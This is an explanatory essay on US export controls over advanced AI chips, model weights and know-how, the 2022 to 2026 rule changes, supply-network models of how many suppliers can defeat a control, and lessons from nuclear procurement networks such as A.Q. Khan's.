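# Can Export Controls on AI Chips, Model Weights and Know-How Survive Supply from Many Sources?

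## What do the controls cover, and how do they work?

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and knowledge may leave its territory, and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit the computing power that China and a number of other countries can use for artificial intelligence. The controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A chip that trains a shopping assistant, for example, can also train a model that helps to design weapons. Congress gave the President power over such exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the President exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department, as GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, explains. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants the licences.

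Most of the rules are licence requirements. The exporter must first ask BIS for permission, which BIS may give, refuse or attach conditions to. BIS can therefore change which exports it approves without changing the list of what needs a licence. News reports tend to call these rules a ban, and for the most powerful chips bound for China they came close to one for several years.

A buyer whom BIS turns down can still try brokers with stock, data centres abroad that rent out computing, domestic chipmakers, models that anyone can download, and engineers who change jobs. Whether the controls can survive that many sources depends first on which of them the law covers.

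### What a frontier model is made from

BIS described how AI models are made when it justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers first design the model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and write it in code. At this stage the model's outputs are close to meaningless. Developers then train it by feeding in large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs improve. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but weights are not, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

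Training frontier models also takes large clusters of advanced chips. Leading developers have increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade. BIS concluded from this that a government could usefully control both the chips and the weights.

Only the chips are under firm control today. A data centre's buildings, power supply and cooling mostly fall outside the AI rules, which apply to the chips inside and, since November 2026, to some of the customers who rent them. Model weights had an entry on the control list for less than two years, and BIS never enforced it. Skilled people may travel and change employers. The law restricts the release of controlled technology to them, but the list has no entry for skill in training models as such.

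### One shipment, step by step

Suppose an American distributor receives an order from a cloud company in Oman for 100 servers, each holding eight Nvidia H100 chips. A real order like this would go through the checks described below.

The distributor begins with classification. Every item on the Commerce Control List has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so building a chip into a server changes the code and leaves the duty in place. Whether the H100 belongs under 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS (2023) defined in its rule of October 2023:

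TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C). Neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations, so in practice an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length.

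Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 494.5 MacTOPS, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The result is nearly the same at 8 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip zeros. One H100's TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement starts.

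If the only threshold were per chip, manufacturers could avoid it by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. So BIS added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls under the strictest part of the entry if its density reaches 5.92. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres stay outside the entry if their TPP is under 4,800, as is the case for most gaming cards.

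The licence requirement also depends on the destination. These items need a licence for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that are also in either of two groups of favoured partners. Oman is in D:4, and China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Singapore and three others, citing the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully sold item is redirected to a forbidden destination or user.

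Then the distributor has to find out who the customer is. If the cloud company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, the requirement applies anywhere in the world, so supplying a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Tokyo needs a licence even when supplying a Japanese company there does not. This has been the case since 17 November 2023, but BIS had to confirm it on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different section of the regulations, and when BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

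The distributor also checks the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods. BIS adopted a rule extending listings to the affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it in November 2025 with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

End use is the hardest thing to check remotely. An end-use control requires a licence based on what an item will be used for or who will use it, as well as what the item is. One has covered supercomputers in China since 2022. Some end-use controls are catch-all controls, which apply even to unlisted items if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the government tells the exporter about one. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that should prompt exporters to ask more questions. It added five in 2023 and eight more in 2024.

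Our distributor finds nothing wrong and applies for a license. Under the 2023 rule, BIS reviews applications for places like Oman with a presumption of approval. It would have applied a presumption of denial if the same servers were going to China or to a Chinese-owned company in Oman.

Suppose BIS approves, and two years later the cloud company sells forty of the servers to a dealer in a third country. That sale is a re-export, and it can also need a US licence. So can a sale to another firm inside Oman, which the regulations call an in-country transfer. The servers stay under US jurisdiction through every resale, but US inspectors do not accompany them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can verify end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

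### Goods made abroad, and exports that stay at home

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the H100, and a server containing it may go from an assembly plant in Asia to its buyer without entering the United States. The US government claims authority over such servers through the foreign direct product rules. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that these rules bring certain foreign-made goods under US law when their makers used American technology, software or tools. Each rule applies only to a particular combination of item, destination, end user or end use. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and equipment, so the rule for advanced chips covers nearly all such chips, and our distributor's Taiwanese competitor would need the same American licence.

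Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, called a deemed export, even though nothing is shipped. If a chip designer in California shows controlled design files to a colleague who is a Chinese national without US permanent residence, the release counts as an export to China, and the employer needs a licence first.

An is-informed letter is narrower still. In it, Commerce tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. Commerce can do this overnight, without publishing a rule. Nvidia received such a letter about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, about six weeks before the first general controls on such chips.

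In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that renting out computing power over a network was not an export and fell outside the regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The November 2026 rule narrows that exemption.

### How the rules changed, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, for China. A chip needed both high processing performance and fast links to other chips to fall under the rule. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chips with reduced data links and, in the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic.
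- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed, brought in performance density, and extended the controls to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. This seems to have closed the legal route. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the new definition covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced lawful workarounds.
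- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and on more chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips to every country, and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.
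- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chip sales to China.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, weights entry included, and adds controls on rented computing, on chip foundries and on the five extra countries. The worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips survived, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

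The January 2026 change shows that licensing policy can shift substantially while the control list stays the same. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its main example is Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The two chips therefore have the same TPP, which is more than three times the level at which the licence requirement begins. The H200 still needs a licence for China, but BIS is now more likely to grant one.

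The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, though it may test only a sample. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports.

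The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries and sales to a Chinese company's data centre abroad kept the presumption of denial. A Chinese firm thus had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Tokyo. The policy seems better suited to routing the trade through one channel that American officials can count and tax than to keeping computing power out of Chinese hands.

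### The other governments

Some of the scarcest inputs come from outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. These machines are a chokepoint, meaning a necessary input with one or very few suppliers, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China. Japanese firms make much of the other equipment, and Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools since July 2023. In 2025, Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, added Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of restricted customers.

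### Four measures of success

A control can work in part, so scoring it as either working or broken is too crude. The forty resold servers, for example, might end up in Shenzhen, but a year late and at twice the price, and a customs officer might later find the invoices.

The control failed at denial, at least for those 320 chips. Denial means that the buyer goes without the capability or gets too little of it to matter. Whether the control failed for China as a whole depends on how many chips China obtained in total, since a frontier cluster needs many thousands.

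Delay is the time between when the buyer would have had the capability in an open market and when it did. A year's delay is long because a new generation of chips arrives about every year. Added cost includes the doubled price and less visible expenses, such as hardware without a warranty, engineers' time spent getting by with weaker chips, and money put into a domestic industry earlier than the market would have justified. Both measures require an estimate of what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe directly.

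Detection means that the authorities learn of the trade. If they discover a diversion early, they may be able to stop it, which turns detection into denial. Even a late discovery can give investigators the names of the dealer, the freight company and the bank, each of which may also serve other buyers.

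## When can many suppliers defeat a control?

A buyer who can call thirty brokers is sometimes much harder to stop than a buyer who can call only one, but sometimes the extra brokers make almost no difference.

### The scarcest part sets the limit

In a hypothetical case, suppose a buyer needs several different parts, and the authorities block each supplier independently with probability q. If a part has k suppliers, the authorities block all of them with probability q^k, so the buyer gets that part with probability 1 − q^k. The probability of getting every part is the product of these probabilities.

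If q = 0.8 and three parts have ten suppliers each, the buyer gets any given part with probability 1 − 0.8^10, about 0.893, and all three with probability 0.893^3, about 0.71. A control that stops four suppliers in five therefore still fails most of the time. If one of the parts has only one supplier, the buyer's chance of getting that part is 0.2, and the chance of getting all three drops to 0.2 × 0.893^2, about 0.16.

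Adding suppliers of the plentiful parts hardly helps the buyer. Going from ten suppliers of each to twenty raises the buyer's chance from 0.16 to just under 0.20, and no number of suppliers could raise it above 0.20. Adding a second supplier of the scarce part instead would raise it from 0.16 to 0.29. A government with few inspectors should therefore worry much more about lithography machines than about server racks.

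The model's weak point is its assumption that suppliers are independent. Real suppliers often share a hub, an actor such as a distributor, a bank or a freight company through which many of a network's links pass. If all ten brokers for one part buy from the same distributor, and the authorities stop that distributor with probability 0.8, the ten brokers give the buyer no better chance than one would. The buyer's chance of success falls back to 0.16, even if the authorities stop none of the brokers. Whether many suppliers can defeat a control therefore depends heavily on how many hubs the network has, which analysts of nuclear procurement still dispute.

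The economists Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, use the same formula for ordinary industry, where the trouble comes from strikes, fires and late deliveries. They write the chance that a firm can produce as

(1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

where m is the number of essential inputs, n the number of possible suppliers of each, x the chance that a given supply relationship works, and r the chance that the supplier is itself able to produce. With x = 0.2, r = 1, n = 10 and m = 3, this is the illustration above. What they add is r, because suppliers need suppliers too.

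If each supplier also needs three parts with ten possible sources each, and so on up the chain, the chance of success falls with each added layer. It is 0.71 with one layer, as before, 0.48 with two, 0.26 with three and 0.07 with four. But if the authorities block each link with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the chance settles at about 0.85 however long the chain gets. Elliott and colleagues call the threshold between these two outcomes a precipice. Near it, a small loss of reliability across all links can make a whole network fail, even one that would have survived the failure of individual firms.

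A smuggled server is a finished product, so its buyer faces only one layer of suppliers. A country that wants to make its own chips faces many, because the factory needs machines, the machines need lenses and lasers, and those need their own suppliers. The same leaky control should therefore work much better against a country making chips than against a buyer importing servers. The model exaggerates this difference because everyone in it gets only one attempt. Real manufacturers try again, redesign the product to avoid the missing part, or learn to make the part themselves.

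### Detection and interception

Smugglers who supply a large buyer have to keep shipping. If each shipment independently has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that twenty shipments all go undetected is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The authorities therefore have about a 64% chance of detecting at least one.

How much detection hurts the buyer depends on when it happens and how the authorities respond. If customs officers seize the shipments they detect but learn nothing about the others, the buyer still receives nineteen out of twenty on average. If the first seizure exposes the route and the authorities close it, the buyer receives about twelve on average. If investigators discover the trade only two years later, from invoices, the buyer already has all twenty. The chance of at least one detection is 64% in all three cases.

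The number of prosecutions is therefore a poor guide to how much hardware a control has kept from its target. (The 5% is invented, and estimates of the true rate for AI chips are rough.) Late discovery is still useful, for example as a deterrent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes a related argument about chips with built-in controls. It argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so the realistic aim against a government with good laboratories is a chip that shows evidence of tampering, an approach modelled on international nuclear inspections.

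That works best against a government that has signed a treaty and fears exposure. A Chinese company that buys smuggled servers has signed no such treaty. BIS can put the company on the Entity List, but because it already cannot get the chips legally, it has less to lose from being listed than the dealer who sold them.

### Complete sets and growing quantities

In the cases so far, the buyer has needed a complete set of parts. This is true of a company building a chip factory or a state building its first nuclear weapon, since nine-tenths of the parts are worth little to either.

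Computing power mostly works differently, because each additional chip adds to it. Suppose ten brokers each offer 10,000 chips, and authorities again block each broker with probability 0.8. The buyer has an 89% chance of getting some chips and can expect 20,000 on average. The chance of getting at least half of the 100,000 is about 3%, and the chance of getting them all is about one in ten million. Judged only by whether any chips get through, this control would probably fail, but it keeps out four-fifths of them on average.

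Even many suppliers may fail to defeat a control on chips. Chips in a training cluster need fast links and enough electricity, so a few hundred chips scattered among a dozen owners are no substitute for a cluster. With model weights, one supplier is enough, because a single leak delivers the whole model.

The quantity a buyer needs also keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Smugglers who want to keep their share of new capacity have to increase their supply just as fast. If their shipments stay the same size, smugglers who make twenty this year need to make fifty next year. At a 5% risk of detection per shipment, the chance that at least one is detected rises from 64% to 92%.

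A buyer who stops adding AI chips quickly falls behind. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and according to Epoch AI the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a buyer who matched the record once and then stopped adding chips would have an eighth of the record capacity after 21 months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total capacity tripled in 2025.

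Old chips may also fall out of use, but this is less clear. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that a data centre with a fixed power supply may earn more by scrapping working chips and installing new ones, because each generation does more computing per watt. But according to the software engineer and blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

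Epoch AI defines a chip's frontier lifespan as the time from its release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. After that, the chip can still run models for customers for years. The economic argument for scrapping old chips also assumes that the owner can buy better ones. An owner whom the controls cut off from new chips has good reason to keep the old ones running, so smuggled hardware may stay in service longer in China than it would in the United States.

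### The chokepoint argument

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the best-known explanation of why a world economy with so many firms still has scarce parts and hubs. Businesses prefer partners who are already well connected, because large networks are cheaper to use and more useful to join. Over time, a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Nobody designs them as weapons, but the government whose territory they sit on, most often the United States, can watch what passes through them or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

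Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its allies have used it both to trace money and to shut countries out. By contrast, the US government could watch a great deal of internet traffic, but it lacked the domestic laws and agencies to make American companies cut others off. Farrell and Newman conclude that a government needs both authority over the hub and institutions able to use it, and that governments that share hubs have to act together.

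US law reaches almost every advanced chip in the world, but officials see little of what happens to a chip after its sale. This is nearly the reverse of the US position on the internet. Farrell and Newman also say the strategy fails in markets like oil, which has so many sellers that no single point controls it. Advanced chips resemble SWIFT when they leave the factory, but become more like oil once dealers trade them.

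Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets a stricter test for a chokepoint. One country or a close alliance must dominate the market, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the country that cuts off supply must suffer much less than its target. Medical masks failed the second condition. The United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Refined rare earths meet that condition because a new mine typically takes nine years to start producing.

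AI chips easily pass the first test, since Nvidia alone has more than 85% of the market by Fishman's figure. They do well on the second test for now, partly because of software. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that buyers of a rival chip may have to rewrite programs and retrain engineers even when the hardware is good enough. The third test is harder to judge, since American firms give up sales in a very large market.

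Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, adds the condition that the target must need the final product for its purposes. If China can get what it wants from AI with weaker chips or smaller models, even a perfect chokepoint on the best chips denies it less than the hardware figures suggest.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

The main objection is that each use of a chokepoint prompts its targets to build around it. Shrivastava and Jash (2025), in *China's semiconductor conundrum*, go furthest, calling the American chokepoint strategy a fallacy that has sped up the Chinese innovation it was supposed to hold back. Farrell and Newman themselves wrote that when the United States moved to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Beijing appeared to start a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chips. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in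 *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, provide systematic evidence. They used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the semiconductor controls with more domestic research and development.

The reaction is real, but it is unclear how much of it the AI chip controls caused, since the ZTE episode dates from 2018, four years before the first of them. Without them, China would probably have kept building a chip industry, though perhaps more slowly and with less help from Chinese customers, who could have kept buying from Nvidia.

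Clayton and colleagues also argue that even a small rival supplier can remove most of a country's power over an input, which looks very bad for export controls. Most of the loss comes as the rival grows from 1% of the market to 10%. When a country controls 95% of the supply, its target has almost no alternative, but at 85% the target has enough of one to resist. Their example is finance, where Russia built up its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after 2014, which weakened the effect of the 2022 sanctions. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by the same economists, estimates that countries could gain much of this protection by diversifying only a few key sectors.

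This argument applies only partly to chips, because it is about coercion. A medium-sized country can ignore a threat to cut it off if it can move its payments to a supplier with a tenth of the world market. The chip controls aim mainly to limit how much computing China has, and a supplier with a tenth of the world's chips can provide only that tenth. The steep drop in leverage matters if Washington wants concessions from Beijing, but if it wants a lead in computing, the loss is closer to proportional to the supplier's share.

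The two aims also call for opposite policies, as Fishman points out. A government that wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan should let China grow dependent on American chips and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve, while one that wants to weaken China's capabilities should cut off supply now, before China has a substitute. Clayton and colleagues recommend restraint, because a power that promises to limit its demands gives others less reason to leave its network. That advice is sound for the first aim, but applying it to the second would mean selling the chips that the control exists to withhold.

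Moderately strict controls may work best, according to a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues (2026) cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In the model, very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, and very lax ones allow constant evasion. Fishman warns against reaching moderate strictness in small steps, because the target starts to adapt as soon as the first measure appears and is better prepared for each later one. The United States has largely introduced its controls in steps, from the first chip rules of October 2022 to the controls on rented computing of November 2026.

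## What do nuclear procurement networks show?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of buyers assembling a forbidden capability from many suppliers. The hardest step is making the explosive material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries that had to buy the technology to enrich uranium mostly chose the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the useful form of uranium from the rest. A weapons programme needs hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, and the more advanced type that Pakistan built has about a hundred different parts.

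Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya all tried to buy nuclear weapons technology abroad. Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Libya never got them.

### Pakistan buys in Europe, 1975 to 1987

In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, left his job at the Dutch plant of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. He took back to Pakistan centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, as the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* recounts. Pakistani industry was too weak to make the centrifuges on its own. Three decades later, Pakistan still depended on foreign spare parts and special materials, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006).

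Firms or agents in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain, Turkey and the United States took part in the trade, and shipments and payments went through the United Arab Emirates. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) reports that Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. Slebos may have been boasting, but Khan plainly had no shortage of sellers. Khan later recalled that they "literally begged us to buy their equipment". Many industrialists reasoned that if they refused an order, somebody else would take it.

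Turkey shows how the checks failed. During the late 1970s and 1980s, the United States sent Turkey dozens of diplomatic protests about electrical components, many of them American-made, that Turkish firms were shipping to Pakistan. The Turkish government replied that its export laws gave it no power to interfere. It later passed a stronger law but barely enforced it. The US government would not officially acknowledge Turkey's role, because US law would then have required it to cut off military aid to a NATO ally.

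The United States knew about Pakistan's nuclear procurement but came to treat it as less important than the war in Afghanistan. The National Security Agency routinely intercepted faxes and telexes from German and Swiss firms, and the *Washington Post* named Khan in 1979. In April of that year the United States cut off aid to Pakistan, as its law required. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Pakistan became the route for American help to the Afghan resistance. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that policy toward Pakistan "cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The Reagan administration pushed through $3.2 billion in aid and a six-year waiver of the sanctions. In a classified letter in 1984, the US ambassador in Islamabad praised the CIA station chief's discoveries about the bomb programme and added that he would sleep better if the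 station found out less.

Khan claimed that Pakistan was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, dated the bomb itself to 1987, twelve years after Khan's return. The United States reimposed sanctions in 1990, once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

### Iraq buys a supplier

In 1987 Iraq bought part of a German company, H+H Metalform, which then supplied Iraqi missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and on-site expert help, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Part-ownership gave Iraq a way around end-use checks, which depend on exporters being willing to ask their customers awkward questions.

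Another German company, Leybold Heraeus, together with its sister firms, was a major supplier to secret weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, date the company's reform to the early 1990s. Stricter controls on this one corporate group might have hurt all four programmes.

Iraq also worked on an older enrichment method, which the United States had used during the Second World War. Western intelligence agencies seem to have misjudged this badly. Dennis suggests in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in the CIA's journal, that they expected Iraq to build on other states' progress rather than repeat the American effort of the 1940s. Governments understood too little about what Iraq could do and was doing, whereas they knew a great deal about Pakistan's efforts but chose other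 priorities.

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design, help with enrichment, and purchases from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. The Iraqi scientists suspected a sting and advised asking for a sample. War began three months later, and former leaders of Iraq's nuclear programme told inspectors that no sample came.

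Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb for most of a decade without building one. In April 1991 the UN Security Council forbade Iraq to have nuclear weapons or the means to make them, and inspectors then destroyed its equipment. Export controls may have slowed the programme, but defeat in war ended it. Albright (1997) points out in *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraq kept much of the know-how.

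### Khan becomes the seller, 1987 to 2003

By the late 1980s Khan had suppliers, shippers and working designs, and he began selling, first to Iran in about 1987. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) reports that in 1994 and 1995 Khan's business partner in Dubai, B.S.A. Tahir, sold Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment for $3 million. Pakistan had replaced that model with a better one. The 500 machines Iran received in those years could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year.

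North Korea seems to have traded missiles for Pakistani centrifuge technology. Pakistan had been buying the missiles for cash, but it ran short of foreign currency around 1996 and apparently offered the technology instead. By 2001 North Korean agents were trying to buy parts for about 4,000 centrifuges. They bought metal tubes from a German company and shipped them with papers that named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the recipient. The authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt.

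Libya placed by far the largest order. It bought 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and then 200 more, all of the older model, and then ordered 10,000 of the better one, or about a million components. A plant of that size could have made enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Libya also ordered a workshop for making more centrifuges and received drawings for a nuclear weapon. Braun and Chyba cite an estimate that Libyan purchases alone earned the network about $100 million.

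About half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East made the parts. One Malaysian factory made 15% of the parts destined for Libya, and its owners seem not to have known what they were for. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company made gas-handling equipment. The workshops shipped their goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya.

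Turkey and South Africa both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. Their membership helped the network. Albright and Hinderstein found that companies in member states could import from other members with almost no check on end use. Malaysia was outside the group and had weak export laws, and Dubai's free-trade zone applied few meaningful controls to goods passing through.

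American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and Western agencies suspected the sales to Iran by the early 1990s. When American officials raised the subject, Pakistan denied everything, and the Americans could not or would not produce enough evidence to persuade it. By 2000 US agencies had partly penetrated the network. They and their British counterparts let it keep operating until October 2003, when they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way to Libya. Inspectors there found Malaysian-made parts for at least a thousand centrifuges. They missed the Turkish parts on board, which went on to Tripoli and were discovered only in March 2004.

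During those three years of watching, the agencies identified the network's members and its largest customer. But Libya told inspectors that it received the weapon drawings in late 2001 or early 2002, when the agencies already had sources inside the network. Seizing a ship can recover metal parts, but it can do nothing about documents that a buyer has already had time to copy.

Libya renounced its programme in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. It prosecuted none of the other Pakistanis it had detained, and a year later many of the prosecutions in other countries had hardly begun.

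### A ring of buyers, or one seller?

Braun and Chyba took the network as a warning about the future of export controls, which are based on the assumption that a few advanced countries make the essential goods. They saw Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya swapping centrifuges, missiles, money and uranium, and called such groups "proliferation rings". They expected the members to build up their own factories, rely less on the advanced suppliers, and eventually make the controls "moot". They also expected each exchange to make the next programme cheaper and quicker.

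The swaps did happen, and some predated the network. Libya gave Pakistan money and uranium in the 1970s, according to the Washington Institute. There is less evidence of the predicted break with advanced suppliers. Most of the equipment for Libya's workshop came from Europe, much of it from or through Spain and Italy. The workshops in Turkey and elsewhere imported metals and components. North Korea was still placing an order in Germany in 2001. Braun and Chyba themselves count the interception of that order as a success for the controls, although North Korea had by then made a good deal of progress.

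*Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) disputes the shape of the network, describing it as a star with Pakistan at the centre and customers at the points. It concludes that the sensible policy was to put pressure on the centre. It recommends combining diplomatic and economic rewards with credible threats and clear red lines, and argues against trying to overthrow the customers' governments.

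The way the network ended supports this. One seizure and one customer's confession exposed suppliers on several continents, which years of protests to individual countries had failed to do. Khan's network resembled the earlier example of ten brokers who all buy from one distributor. His customers dealt with many firms, but the firms worked from Pakistani designs, Tahir handled the money, and most of what inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai.

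Even so, it was hard to put pressure on the centre of the network. The United States had known about Khan for more than twenty years, and for much of that time it had wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, first against the Soviet Union and then against the Taliban. It is also unclear how many of the sales the Pakistani government could have stopped under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reports a middle view from Albright, in which the sales to North Korea had some high-level backing while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. The government could have stopped sales it had approved, but to stop the others it would have had to police a national hero who ran the most important part of its own weapons programme.

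Not every capability disappeared with Khan. Albright and Hinderstein described leaders in Switzerland, Britain, the Emirates, Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia, and warned in 2005 that some of them might regroup. The network thus had one main hub and several smaller ones. Montgomery's star model fits the evidence up to 2003 better, though the smaller hubs could have traded with one another if they had had another decade.

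### How much time did the buyers save?

Montgomery's other argument is about tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing the work and find hard to pass on in documents. A drawing gives the dimensions of a part but may not show why the designer chose them or what to try when the part cracks.

The history of weapons laboratories suggests that having the designs is not enough to build a working bomb quickly. The Soviet Union had detailed American bomb plans from its spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to produce a bomb, slightly longer than the original project, as Dennis recounts. Much of that time went into building a nuclear industry. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff had access to everything that the first one, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device.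 They were also trying new designs, so inexperience was not the only cause. China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and Dennis thinks this did little to speed Pakistan up.

Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", meaning that it delays a determined state without stopping it. The delay can shrink when machines replace manual skill. Copying DNA in a laboratory once required a technician with unusually good hands, but can now be done with a machine that anyone can buy and learn to use. States can also hire people who have the skill, as Iran appears to have done by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. That seems to have been unusual, since the mass exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states that many feared in the 1990s never happened, according to Physics Today's *Learning to build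 the bomb*.

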